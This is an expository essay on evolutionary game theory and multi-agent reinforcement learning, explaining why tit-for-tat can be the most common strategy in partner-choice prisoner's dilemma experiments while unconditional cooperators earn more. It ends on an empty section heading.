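# Why the most common strategy in a learning population need not earn the highest reward

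## How a strategy's share and its reward are related

A learning population is a group of agents (people, animals or computer programs) that change their behaviour in response to rewards. The most common behaviour in such a group need not be the best rewarded. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained artificial agents that could choose their own partners. Most learned to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, but the few that cooperated with everybody earned more.

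A strategy is a complete rule for how an agent behaves, and its share is the fraction of the population using it at a given time. The most common strategy need not earn the highest reward. How surprising this is depends on which reward we mean and how the agents acquired their strategies. Explaining this takes a little game theory, mostly about one small game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the payoffs that Anastassacos and colleagues used, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. So whatever the partner does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0) and lowers the partner's by 3. Two players who each maximize their own payoff will therefore both defect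 and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

When the game is repeated, a player who defects in one round can lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds. Taking turns at exploiting each other averages only 2 per round, which is worse than steady cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument applies to players who reason backwards from the end, and agents that learn by trial and error may never discover it.

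An agent that sees only its partner's last move has four possible strategies, because it can cooperate or defect in response to each of the two moves. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the partner's move. Tit-for-tat repeats it. Reverse tit-for-tat does the opposite, defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors. In the textbook game, the same two players meet repeatedly, so the agent is responding to a move its partner made against it. If partners change between rounds, the partner may have made that move against someone else.

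### Five things "reward" can mean

The table gives the total that a player collects over ten rounds with one partner, when tit-for-tat opens by cooperating.

| Player's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Payoff per game is the average reward from a single round, such as 3 for a tit-for-tat player facing another, or 1.3 for a defector facing tit-for-tat. Return per episode is an agent's total reward from all the games it plays in one episode, which is one complete run of play. The two measures give the same ranking if all agents play equally often, but can give different rankings if some play more than others. For example, an agent that plays 60 games at 2.5 each earns 150, while one that plays 40 games at 3 each earns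 120.

Self-play payoff is what a strategy earns when everyone uses it. Here, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat each earn 30, and always-defect earns 10. Switching payoff is what one agent would earn by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs. In a population of defectors, a lone agent that switches to tit-for-tat gets 9 instead of 10, even though tit-for-tat has three times the self-play payoff of always-defect. In a population of unconditional cooperators, a lone agent that switches to always-defect gets 40 instead of 30. A population is in a Nash equilibrium when no agent can gain by switching alone, and such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

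Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match. It draws with cooperators and loses to always-defect by 13 to 9. But in a large population split evenly between tit-for-tat and always-defect, with random pairing, tit-for-tat players average 19.5 per match and defectors 11.5. Ranking the two strategies by matches won would therefore put the lower-scoring one first.

In the table, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat earn the same rewards except against defectors, where tit-for-tat earns more. So if agents meet at random, play equally often and never make mistakes, always-cooperate can at best tie with tit-for-tat in any mixture of the three strategies. This makes the partner-choice result odd, because if unconditional cooperators do earn more, at least one of those conditions must have failed.

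### Payoff sets a share's growth, not its size

The standard model of changing shares is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978 for biological populations. Write $x_i$ for the share of strategy $i$, $u_i$ for what it currently earns per game and $\bar{u}$ for the population average. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}).$$

*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) describes a strategy's share as growing at a per-capita rate proportional to how far the strategy's payoff exceeds the average. With two strategies, A and B, the average cancels out, and the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, $x_A/x_B$, rises at the rate $u_A - u_B$, the difference between their payoffs. The ratio at any moment therefore depends on where the population started and on the sum of all the payoff differences since, of which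 the current difference is a tiny part.

Suppose A has a share of 10% and earns 0.5 more per game than B, which has the other 90%. The ratio of A's share to B's starts at 1 to 9, so its logarithm has to rise by ln(9), about 2.2, before the shares are equal. The logarithm rises by 0.5 per unit of time, so this takes ln(9)/0.5, or about 4.4 units. From a starting share of 1%, it would take about 9.2 units. The unit is arbitrary and depends on how often agents revise their strategies. Until the shares are equal, B is more common even though it earns less, because the population is still adjusting.

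A lead over the average is also a purely relative matter. Let a fraction $x$ of a large population cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with random partners. A cooperator earns $3x$ on average and a defector $3x + 1$, so defectors lead by 1 at every mixture and cooperators eventually die out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* entry shows for the game in general. Meanwhile the population average, $1 + 2x$, slides from 3 towards 1. The winning strategy really does out-earn its rival all the way down, and it is the one with the lower self-play payoff. (In some coordination games, too, a population can settle on the convention that pays everybody less, because that convention is the safer choice when partners are unreliable.)

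At a rest point of the replicator equation, the strategies' shares have stopped changing, so every surviving strategy must earn exactly the average reward. The usual example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest a prize worth $V$ and an injury lowers an animal's reward by $C$. Two hawks fight and average $(V-C)/2$ each, a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves split it. If $V = 2$ and $C = 10$, hawks get −4 against each other and 2 against doves, while doves get 0 against hawks and 1 against each other. When a fraction $p$ of the population are hawks, a hawk expects $2 - 6p$ and a dove expects $1 - p$. These are equal at $p = 0.2$, where doves make up 80% of the population and both strategies earn 0.8 on average.

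The mixture of 80% doves and 20% hawks is stable. At 30% hawks, a hawk earns 0.2 and a dove 0.7, so hawks decline. At 10% hawks, a hawk earns 1.4 and a dove 0.9, so hawks spread. A dove earns 1 against another dove, and a hawk earns −4 against another hawk. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works the same example with an injury cost of 4, where the population splits evenly and everyone earns 0.5. Changing the cost changes the shares a lot, but in both cases hawks and doves still earn the same as each other, so the doves' four-to-one majority in the 80/20 population doesn't indicate which strategy earns more.

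Under the replicator equation, a payoff gap between two surviving strategies means that the shares are still changing. A lasting gap requires something the equation leaves out. One possible cause is chance combined with mutation, the random adoption of other strategies. In *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) studied finite populations in which shares keep fluctuating, and asked which strategy has the highest average share in the long run. One of their games has cooperators, defectors and "loners" who stay out. Cooperators get 10 from each other and 1 from defectors, defectors get 11 from cooperators and 2 from each other, and any encounter with a loner gives both sides 0. Defectors earn more than cooperators in every state of this population except when everybody is a loner. Yet when mutations are rare, cooperators have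 the highest average share in the long run.

When mutations are rare, the population is nearly always uniform, so a strategy's share depends on how easily a single mutant of one type can take over a population of another. For each pair of strategies, Antal and colleagues compute a score: the strategy's payoffs against itself and its rival, minus the rival's payoffs against the strategy and against itself. Cooperators beat loners by 10 on this score and lose to defectors by 2, while defectors beat loners by only 2. Cooperators therefore lead with a total of 8, followed by defectors with 4 and loners with −12. Above about two mutations per generation, defectors overtake cooperators. The result proves that the most common strategy need not earn the highest reward, but the effect is not dramatic because the result holds for weak selection, where payoffs affect reproduction only slightly and every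 long-run share stays close to a third.

The same formula does not explain why unconditional cooperators' earnings rise above those of tit-for-tat. When applied to ten-round matches with the payoffs in the table, it ranks tit-for-tat first, always-defect second and always-cooperate last at every mutation rate.

### Copying others and learning from one's own rewards

The replicator equation comes from biology, but a population can follow it without births or deaths if agents tend to copy the strategies of others who earn more, which is called payoff-biased copying. In the version that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos analyse, an agent occasionally looks at one other agent picked at random. If the other earns more, the agent switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The net flow from strategy $j$ to strategy $i$ is $x_i x_j (u_i - u_j)$, and summing over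 all $j$ gives $x_i(u_i - \bar{u})$. A rare strategy spreads slowly at first, even if its reward is high, because hardly any agents see it.

Reinforcement learning uses different information. In Q-learning, the method that Anastassacos and colleagues used, each agent estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. After acting, it moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the best value it expects from the next situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes departs from that choice at random to explore. Other agents' rewards play no part in this procedure, so an agent playing tit-for-tat cannot notice that a neighbour who cooperates with everybody is doing better.

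By exploring, such an agent can learn something about the payoff it would get from switching. In a small group, that payoff can differ permanently from what the agents already using the other strategy earn. Take the hawk-dove game above with ten animals, two hawks and eight doves, each meeting every other once. A hawk meets one hawk and eight doves and collects 12. A dove meets two hawks and seven doves and collects 7. A dove that turned hawk would still meet two hawks and seven doves, but would collect 6. A hawk that turned dove would drop from 12 to 8. No animal can gain by switching, so the doves, 80% of the group, each go on earning little more than half of what a hawk earns.

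If the agents in this group are copiers, the group behaves differently. A dove sees a hawk earning 12 and becomes a hawk, which leaves three hawks and seven doves, all earning 6. The copying then stops because everyone earns the same, and everyone is worse off than before. A dove that learned only from its own rewards would try hawk, find that 6 is less than 7, and go back. So in this example, the gap lasts only in the population whose members respond correctly to their own incentives. In a very large population the effect vanishes, because one agent's switch does not noticeably change whom anyone meets.

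Learners also have trouble discovering the payoff from switching strategies, because they explore one action at a time and a strategy is a whole pattern of actions. A tit-for-tat player who accidentally forgives a defector once has tried only one move of always-cooperate. If the benefit of unconditional cooperation builds up only over many rounds, that move may show only the immediate loss.

### How far the replicator equation describes learners

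Despite these differences, the two kinds of process are connected in a well-known way. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) studies agents that adjust the probabilities of their own actions directly. In the simplest such rule, Cross learning, an agent that plays action $i$ and receives a reward $u$ between 0 and 1 raises that action's probability $\pi_i$ by $\alpha u (1 - \pi_i)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size, and scales down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1.

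Averaging over what the agent might play gives the expected change. Action $i$ comes up with probability $\pi_i$ and gains $\alpha u_i(1-\pi_i)$; any other action $j$ comes up with probability $\pi_j$ and costs action $i$ an amount $\alpha u_j \pi_i$. The sum is

$$\alpha\,\pi_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j \pi_j u_j\Big),$$

which is the replicator equation again, with the probabilities inside one agent's head in place of the shares in a population. As the steps shrink and their number grows, the randomness averages out and the learner follows the equation's path.

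As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, the link between a strategy's share and its reward holds over any fixed stretch of time, so it does not guarantee where learning ends up. The link also requires the learning rule to meet certain conditions. Börgers and Sarin report in their working paper that when these conditions fail, there is also an effect called "probability matching", in which a learner spreads its choices in proportion to how often each one is rewarded instead of concentrating on the best.

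Step size also matters, for both copiers and learners. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos examined a game with two choices, each of which pays more when fewer agents choose it. Under the replicator equation, every mixed population converges to the equilibrium. Under a common learning rule called exponential weights, where an option's probability grows exponentially with its accumulated payoff, large steps overshoot the equilibrium. If the two choices are equally attractive, the population ends up alternating forever between two mirror-image states, with the majority on one choice and then on the other. The crowded choice pays less, so the majority earns less at every step. If the choices differ in attractiveness, large enough steps produce chaos. Copying can also become chaotic, but only when the equilibrium split is fairly even.

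In a population of Cross learners, agents can have different probabilities of playing each action. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) shows that the ordinary replicator equation covers only a special case of how these probabilities evolve across the population. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for two actions. The average probability of the higher-reward action still rises, but its speed depends on the average of $\pi(1-\pi)$ across agents, where $\pi$ is an agent's probability of playing that action. This average is larger when more agents are still undecided. If everyone plays each action half the time, it is 0.25. If half the agents play the first action 95% of the time and the other half play it 5% of the time, the overall mix of behaviour is the same, but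 the average is 0.0475, so the population responds to the same payoff difference about five times more slowly.

A Cross learner whose probability of playing a strategy has reached 0 or 1 never changes again, whatever rewards it receives. Hu and colleagues point out that this creates countless steady states in which rewards play no part. In their public goods game, a many-player prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 1.5 times the fraction of cooperators and a cooperator earns 0.5 less than that. If 80% of the agents are frozen as cooperators and the rest as defectors, the cooperators earn 0.7 per round indefinitely while the defectors earn 1.2. Ianni (2011) makes the related criticism that the Cross rule can fail to learn an equilibrium action even when every alternative earns strictly less. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are an idealisation, but a learner at 99.9% is also nearly stuck.

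Q-learning with exploration avoids this problem but departs further from the replicator equation. Garrido-Merchán gives the limiting equation for agents that explore by choosing better-rated actions more often without ever dropping the worse ones entirely. It adds to the replicator term a second term that pushes all probabilities towards equality, much as mutation does. This equation is exact only for a modified form of Q-learning and approximate for the ordinary one. For large populations, Hu, Leung and colleagues judged the replicator model of Q-learning "inappropriate" in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* and built a different one.

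In the public goods game, defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating, so a population obeying the replicator equation would end with only defectors. The Q-learners that Hu and colleagues simulated levelled off at about 70% defection. The payoff gap therefore lasts, but the rarer behaviour earns less, whereas in the partner-choice experiment it earned more. For any choice between two actions, the equation with exploration predicts that the more common action earns more once the shares stop changing, because the logarithm of the ratio of their shares is then proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Random exploration by itself therefore cannot explain why unconditional cooperators out-earned a tit-for-tat majority. If exploration contributed, it must have done so through how partners reacted to the random moves.

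## Q-learning agents that choose their partners

The claim that unconditional cooperators can out-earn a tit-for-tat majority comes from the partner-choice experiment that Anastassacos and colleagues published in 2020 at AAAI, a major AI conference. Its agents chose their partners, some played more often than others, and they made mistakes, so always-cooperate could earn more or less than tit-for-tat instead of only tying with it.

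### How the experiment worked

The population has 20 agents, and each episode is a series of rounds. In each round, every agent picks one of the other 19 and plays a single prisoner's dilemma with it, with the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The chosen partner cannot refuse, and any number of agents can pick the same one. Each round therefore has 20 two-player games, so an agent plays two on average. An agent that nobody picks plays only the game it chose, while a popular agent may play five or six.

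When choosing a partner, an agent sees only the most recent move of each of the 19 candidates. When playing, it sees only its partner's most recent move, so it has only four possible strategies. Because partners change constantly, an agent can't tell whether another's defection exploited a cooperator or retaliated against a defector.

Each agent has two small neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing, and trains both by Q-learning. Choosing a partner earns no reward in itself, so an agent has to learn both whom to pick and how to play from the payoffs of the games. In many earlier studies, agents received extra rewards for fairness or for influencing others. Anastassacos and colleagues used only the game payoffs, so any cooperation had to come from self-interested learning.

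Both networks explore. The playing network makes a random move with probability 0.05. Half of these moves match what the agent would have done anyway, so an agent departs from its strategy in about 2.5% of its games. The selection network picks a partner at random with probability 0.1. Because all 19 other agents do this, even an agent that none of them prefers gets about one invitation every ten rounds.

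The researchers ran the simulation 14 times and compared it with a control in which the computer paired agents at random. In the control, agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. This is expected, because a good record doesn't help an agent whose partners are assigned at random and defect regardless.

### Four phases

With partner choice, the population also learns to defect at first. For roughly the first 2,500 episodes, the selection networks cannot yet distinguish good partners from bad ones, so choosing is little better than random matching. Almost all agents adopt always-defect, and the population's total reward falls.

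The second phase starts at about episode 2,500, when agents have become better at picking partners whose last move was cooperative. Most of them then defect against the partner they pick. Mutual defection drops steeply and gives way to exploitation, where one player defects and the other cooperates. There is usually someone to exploit, because some agents still cooperate and the rest occasionally do so by accident, through exploration. Even if all 20 agents were defectors, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one of an agent's 19 potential partners had just cooperated this way.

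At this point, agents still mostly defect, but they have become better at finding partners to exploit. Cooperation can grow from here, according to Anastassacos and colleagues, because cooperators get picked more often than defectors and so have more chances to earn rewards. When one cooperator picks another, both get 3. With enough exploration, such games become frequent enough for agents to learn from them, and agents can also start learning to retaliate against exploiters.

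That happens at about episode 5,000, where exploitation falls steeply and the third phase begins. Tit-for-tat is now spreading, so a defector that looks for a partner whose last move was cooperative is increasingly likely to find a tit-for-tat player instead of an unconditional cooperator. The tit-for-tat player sees the defector's record and defects too, so the defector gets 1 instead of the 4 it used to get. From about episode 7,500, mutual cooperation rises steadily.

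The population settles into its final phase between about episodes 10,000 and 15,000. Most agents play tit-for-tat, defectors are scarce, and from about episode 15,000 the great majority of games end in mutual cooperation. The agents overwhelmingly pick partners that cooperated last time.

With more exploration, the population passed through the phases faster but cooperated less overall, and with less exploration it had trouble reaching the cooperative phase at all. The four phases describe one configuration, with networks of 256 units. The researchers tried sizes from 32 to 256 and presented the results for 256, which they found the most consistent and informative.

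Partner choice does not guarantee cooperation either. In earlier experiments with 50 agents, Anastassacos and colleagues found that agents quickly learned to defect whether or not they could choose their partners, even if they started out highly cooperative. Cooperation emerged only when agents could choose their partners and the researchers also added a social norm, a penalty for defecting that grew as cooperation became more common.

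### What punishing a defector costs

A tit-for-tat player earns less than an agent that lets defectors exploit it, which Anastassacos and colleagues explain by reputation. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it defects. Other agents looking for a cooperative partner then see that its last move was a defection and pass it over. An unconditional cooperator loses reward when it meets a defector, but its last visible move is still cooperation, so other agents keep choosing it.

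Suppose that nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat and has just cooperated, and that a defector picks one of them. The tit-for-tat player defects in return and gets 1 instead of 0. In the next round it would normally play two games, one with a partner it picks and one with an agent that picks it, and earn 3 from each. But its record now shows a defection, so nobody picks it, and when it picks a tit-for-tat partner, that partner defects. The player itself cooperates, because its partner's record is cooperative, and gets 0. Over the two rounds it earns 1, whereas an unconditional cooperator would have earned 0 from the defector and then 6 in the next round.

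This example is somewhat harsh on the tit-for-tat player. If it picked an unconditional cooperator in the second round, it would get 3 from that game and end up with 4. But retaliating gains only 1, while a game of mutual cooperation is worth 3, so retaliation lowers the player's total reward if it makes the player lose, on average, more than a third of the value of one such game.

The damage also spreads, because the partner that defected in the second round was only responding to a bad record but now has one too, so others may defect against it. Random mistakes can start such a chain even when there are no defectors.

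Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe the underlying problem more generally. (Musolesi also co-wrote the partner-choice study.) Under a reputation system called image scoring, cooperating raises an agent's standing and defecting lowers it, whoever the partner is. Agents then have little reason to defect against defectors, because doing so harms their own reputation. The partner-choice experiment in effect uses image scoring with a memory of one move.

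Dasgupta and Musolesi also object that such a short memory lets an agent be dishonest by cooperating now and then to attract a partner and then exploiting it. I think this is harder than it sounds in the original design, because an agent's playing network does not receive the agent's own last move as input and so cannot learn to alternate on purpose. The closest strategy to this is reverse tit-for-tat, which earns a good record by cooperating with defectors and then defects against cooperators.

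In their own experiments, Dasgupta and Musolesi separated punishment from defection. After each game, agents could give up some reward to punish another agent. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's public reputation score by 2, while each defection in the game itself lowered an agent's score by 1. Direct punishment promoted cooperation in these populations of five agents, and it worked better in combination with reputation and partner choice. The most cooperative populations also used punishment by third parties, but populations that relied on direct punishment alone earned significantly more.

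### Free-riding on enforcement

Unconditional cooperators also benefit when others punish defectors. Tit-for-tat players make defection unprofitable, so defectors become scarce and unconditional cooperators meet fewer of them. Dasgupta and Musolesi use the term second-order free-riding for enjoying the cooperative society that punishers create without punishing anyone. (First-order free-riding is defecting while others cooperate.) Unconditional cooperators free-ride in this sense because they leave punishment, which lowers the punisher's own reward, to others, though the label is slightly odd for agents that cooperate with everyone.

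In most discussions of the problem, punishing directly reduces the punisher's reward. Here a tit-for-tat player immediately gains 1 by retaliating, and loses reward only through how other agents treat it afterwards. If agents could see whom a defection was aimed at and chose to overlook justified ones, this loss would disappear and tit-for-tat would do at least as well as always-cooperate against defectors.

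The free-riders' advantage also depends on there being few of them. An unconditional cooperator does well when most of the agents around it punish defection. If most agents cooperated unconditionally, a defector could pick a new victim every round and get 4 each time, much as defectors did in the second phase. So even though two or three unconditional cooperators earn a lot, the whole population would not necessarily earn more by joining them. Without mistakes, two unconditional cooperators playing each other earn the same as two agents that punish defection.

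### Why tit-for-tat players do not switch

Q-learners do not see each other's returns or copy each other, so a tit-for-tat player would have to learn from its own experience that forgiving defectors earns a higher reward. Several features of the experiment make this hard.

To change strategy, a tit-for-tat player has to revise its estimate of how valuable cooperating is, compared with defecting, when its partner last defected. Defecting earns an immediate reward of 1, and cooperating earns 0. The benefits of cooperating come later, partly as extra invitations. But a game that never takes place leaves no entry in an agent's memory. If the agent stores each game as a separate step, a lost invitation isn't recorded even as a reward of 0, and it can affect the agent's estimates only indirectly. Anastassacos and colleagues make the general point that an agent can value an action's consequences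 properly only if they show up in its recorded experience.

Retaliation, by contrast, does appear in the games an agent remembers. An agent that has just defected gets a low payoff if it then meets a tit-for-tat player. This probably explains much of how defectors learn to cooperate, and it could also teach tit-for-tat players something about the downside of punishing. But the low payoff comes in a later game with a different partner, so the agent has to connect it to the earlier defection.

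Tit-for-tat players also get little experience of forgiving. In the final phase, they forgive a partner that last defected only when they explore, 2.5% of the time. If 5% of a player's games are with such partners, it forgives in one game in 800. The agents also clear their memories after every episode and train only on recent games, to keep up with the others' changing behaviour, so a single lucky act of forgiveness soon drops out of the data.

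When there are no recent defections, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate behave identically. Which of the two an agent follows then depends on its estimates for how to respond to a defection, which it rarely encounters, and neither its own rewards nor other agents' rewards change those estimates much. Part of tit-for-tat's majority may therefore be left over from the third phase, when defectors were common and retaliating mattered more.

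### How strong the evidence on earnings is

The evidence that tit-for-tat becomes the most common strategy is fairly good. It comes from repeated runs, and the random-matching control shows that partner choice is responsible for the result in this set-up. The evidence on who earns the most is much weaker, because Anastassacos and colleagues show individual agents' rewards only for example episodes of a single simulation. Only a few of the 20 agents cooperate unconditionally, so the comparison relies on a handful of totals, each of which depends on who happened to pick whom.

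The examples do not all favour cooperators either. At episode 7,500, one of the two highest earners always defected. The researchers claim only that tit-for-tat players earn less "at certain stages". Episode 7,500 also falls in a period of rapid change, when mutual cooperation is only beginning its steady rise, so a gap in earnings there could be temporary. Establishing a lasting gap would require average returns for each strategy over many late episodes and all 14 runs.

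Even a reliable gap would not establish the direction of causation. Unconditional cooperation may lead to high rewards, as the reputation account implies. But some high earners might be unconditional cooperators because they happened to meet few defectors, which raised their rewards and gave them few occasions to learn to retaliate.

### More games or better games

The rewards in these examples are returns per episode, so they also depend on how many games each agent played. Each game in this version of the prisoner's dilemma adds 4, 3, 1 or 0 to an agent's total, so being picked more often cannot lower its return if its other games stay the same. Dasgupta and Musolesi note the same advantage in their own model, where agents with a sought-after reputation play more games.

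An invented example of three agents in a ten-round episode shows how large the effect can be. The unconditional cooperator plays the ten games it chose and twenty more by invitation, earning 3 from each of twenty cooperative partners and 0 from each of ten defectors. The tit-for-tat player has lost some invitations by punishing, so it plays fifteen games, all of them mutually cooperative. The defector exploits a cooperator in each of the ten games it chose, as well as the one agent that picked it at random.

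| Strategy | Games | Payoff per game | Return per episode | Return if every payoff were 2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 2 | 60 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 3 | 45 | 15 |
| Always-defect | 11 | 4 | 44 | 22 |

The unconditional cooperator has the highest return and the lowest payoff per game. The last column shows how much the ranking by return depends on the choice of zero point. Subtracting 2 from every payoff preserves the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, and mutual cooperation still earns 2 more than mutual defection. If all agents played equally often, the subtraction could not change their ranking. Here, with everyone's behaviour held fixed, it reverses the ranking because each game with an exploiter now gives the cooperator −2 instead of 0.

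A gap in returns splits exactly into a part due to the number of games and a part due to the payoff per game. Write $n_C$ and $n_T$ for the number of games that the cooperator and the tit-for-tat player play, and $p_C$ and $p_T$ for their payoffs per game. Then

$$n_C p_C - n_T p_T = (n_C - n_T)\,\frac{p_C + p_T}{2} + (p_C - p_T)\,\frac{n_C + n_T}{2}.$$

In the invented episode, the cooperator gains 15 × 2.5 = 37.5 from its 15 additional games and loses 1 × 22.5 = 22.5 from its lower payoff per game, which leaves it 15 ahead. The real experiment could have had the same pattern, or unconditional cooperators could have both played more games and earned more in each, because tit-for-tat players with a bad record suffer retaliation. Both possibilities are consistent with the reputation account.

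Telling them apart would require a log of every game, with each player's strategy and payoff and which player picked the other. Averages by strategy would then give the four numbers in the formula. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues supply part of this for a related model. They count how many different agents pick each type of player and find that unconditional cooperators attract the most. However, this count doesn't show how many games were played, and it has to be combined with payoffs per game.

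*Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) holds the number of games constant by giving every agent exactly one game per round. Any remaining gap in reward must then come from payoffs per game. But this design also removes the main reward for a good reputation, so it addresses a somewhat different question.

Neither method measures the switching payoff, which determines whether a tit-for-tat player is making a mistake. To measure it, one could take a trained population, stop all learning, change one tit-for-tat player into an unconditional cooperator, and replay many episodes with and without the change. This would also remove the problem of lucky agents, since it compares the same agent in the same population. If the agent's return rose, it would have been missing an opportunity. Otherwise, the high returns of the existing cooperators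 would be weak evidence of what others could gain by imitating them.

Anastassacos and colleagues remark that tracking returns alone is insufficient, and they also recorded the outcomes of games, the partners that agents picked and the strategies in use. In the second phase, for example, the population's rewards rose sharply although most agents were still playing always-defect. Rewards rose because exploitation was replacing mutual defection, and a game of exploitation yields 4 in total for the two players, compared with 2 for mutual defection.

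## Later experiments with partner choice

In the 2020 experiment, popular agents played more games than others, everyone could see everyone's last move, and nobody could refuse a defector. Later experiments change these rules. Leung and Turrini let agents leave a partner but not pick the next one, so everyone plays equally often. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung and colleagues still let agents choose partners freely but hide most moves. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, let agents leave but tell them nothing about a new partner. Dasgupta and Musolesi add punishment as a separate action.

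| Study | Games per agent | Information about a new partner | Cooperation late in training | Rewards reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Unequal | Last move | Great majority of games | Individual agents, one run |
| Leung and Turrini | Equal | Last move | About 85% | Individual agents, one run |
| Leung and colleagues | Unequal | Last move the agent saw | Over 90% of games | None by strategy |
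| Russell and colleagues | Equal | None | About 75% | Individual agents, one run |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Unequal | Reputation score | About 90% of agents | Population total only |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because some are shares of agents that were cooperative and others are shares of games in which both players cooperated. Wherever the researchers classified strategies, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate end up as the two main ones. But no study reports average rewards for each strategy, so none directly tests whether unconditional cooperators earn more.

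### When every agent plays equally often

Leung and Turrini's 20 agents play in pairs for 20 rounds per episode. Before each game, each member of a pair sees the other's last move and decides whether to stay. If either leaves, both enter a pool, and the computer pairs its agents at random. The payoffs are the same as in 2020, except that a defector gets 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator.

The agents first learned to defect, as in the 2020 work. Between episodes 500 and 3,000, many learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, a rule called out-for-tat. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate then spread, with tit-for-tat the more common of the two. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, and the figure levelled off at about 85% in longer runs. Populations of 40 and 60 agents behaved almost identically. Defection became dominant when agents were paired at random.

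So cooperation and a tit-for-tat majority do not depend on popular agents playing more games, but the reward gap may. Two agents that cooperate throughout an episode earn 3 × 20 = 60 each, whether they play always-cooperate or tit-for-tat. Leung and Turrini plot every agent's reward at several points in one run, and some agents of both types had already reached 60 by episode 100. They report no gap between the two strategies, though one run of 20 agents could not establish a small one.

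Any gap would have to come from agents that are between stable partners. Suppose an agent meets a defector, leaves, and is then paired with a tit-for-tat player whose last move was cooperation. An always-cooperate agent earns 0 and then 3. A tit-for-tat agent earns 1 from the defector, but its new partner sees that it has just defected and defects in turn, so it earns 0 in the second game. After two games, it has earned 2 less than the always-cooperate agent. Punishing a defector therefore still harms an agent's reputation in this design, which lowers its payoff per game.

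It may not outweigh the benefit of punishing. Cooperative pairs stay together, so defectors are overrepresented in the pool, and tit-for-tat gains 1 from each defector it meets. An agent that meets three defectors before it finds a tit-for-tat player earns the same with either strategy, and one that meets four earns more with tit-for-tat. Either strategy could therefore earn more when the numbers of games are equal.

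The two groups may also be less different than they seem. Leung and Turrini classify an agent by which action it rates higher in each situation, however small the margin. But the agents choose at random, with higher-rated actions more likely. An agent that rates defecting against a defector 1 point above cooperating counts as a tit-for-tat player, yet it still cooperates with defectors 27% of the time.

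### Leaving a defector instead of punishing it

A cooperator that stays with a constant defector for a whole episode earns 0, while the defector earns 100. If the cooperator leaves after one round and finds a lasting cooperative partner, it earns 57, and the defector gains only 5 from their encounter. Leaving thus serves part of the purpose that retaliation served in the 2020 experiment, without adding a defection to the leaver's record. Leung and Turrini argue that this makes out-for-tat far easier to learn than tit-for-tat, because staying with a cooperator is always good and an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector.

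Partner choice also changes what "always-cooperate" means, because the label covers only an agent's moves in the game. Many agents that cooperate unconditionally also leave defectors. By the end of training, nearly half of all agents combined out-for-tat with either tit-for-tat or always-cooperate. An always-cooperate agent that leaves defectors helps deter them, so it free-rides less than one that keeps playing with anyone.

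Leaving a partner is safe only if the next one is likely to be no worse. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024), in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, studied 1,000 agents on a network, each with about 30 neighbours. The agents learned when to cut a tie by Q-learning, but learned their moves in the game by copying neighbours, favouring those with higher total payoffs. Over 90% learned out-for-tat, which means leaving partners who defect, early on. Where defection then took over, some agents went back to staying with defectors, because a replacement would probably defect too.

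Cooperation took over completely only when agents revised their ties often enough relative to how often they copied others. In the hardest version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, while a defector gets 2 from a cooperator, who loses 1. A defector with 20 cooperating and 10 defecting neighbours earns 40, and a cooperator with the same neighbours earns 10. Once the cooperators cut their ties to the defector, it earns nothing. The cooperator loses 1 to each defecting neighbour, so it does better as it drops them. Defectors therefore earn more early in the simulation, and agents that copy high earners too readily spread defection before the ties can change. Making copying more sensitive to payoffs reduced cooperation.

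In this case, the gap in rewards was real but temporary, and acting on it made the population worse off. The experiment can't be used to compare tit-for-tat with always-cooperate, because each agent treated all its neighbours alike. Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025), in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, replaced copying with reinforcement learning and required both agents to consent to a new tie. Their agents reached full cooperation and learned both tit-for-tat and out-for-tat.

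### A minority that earns more from the same number of games

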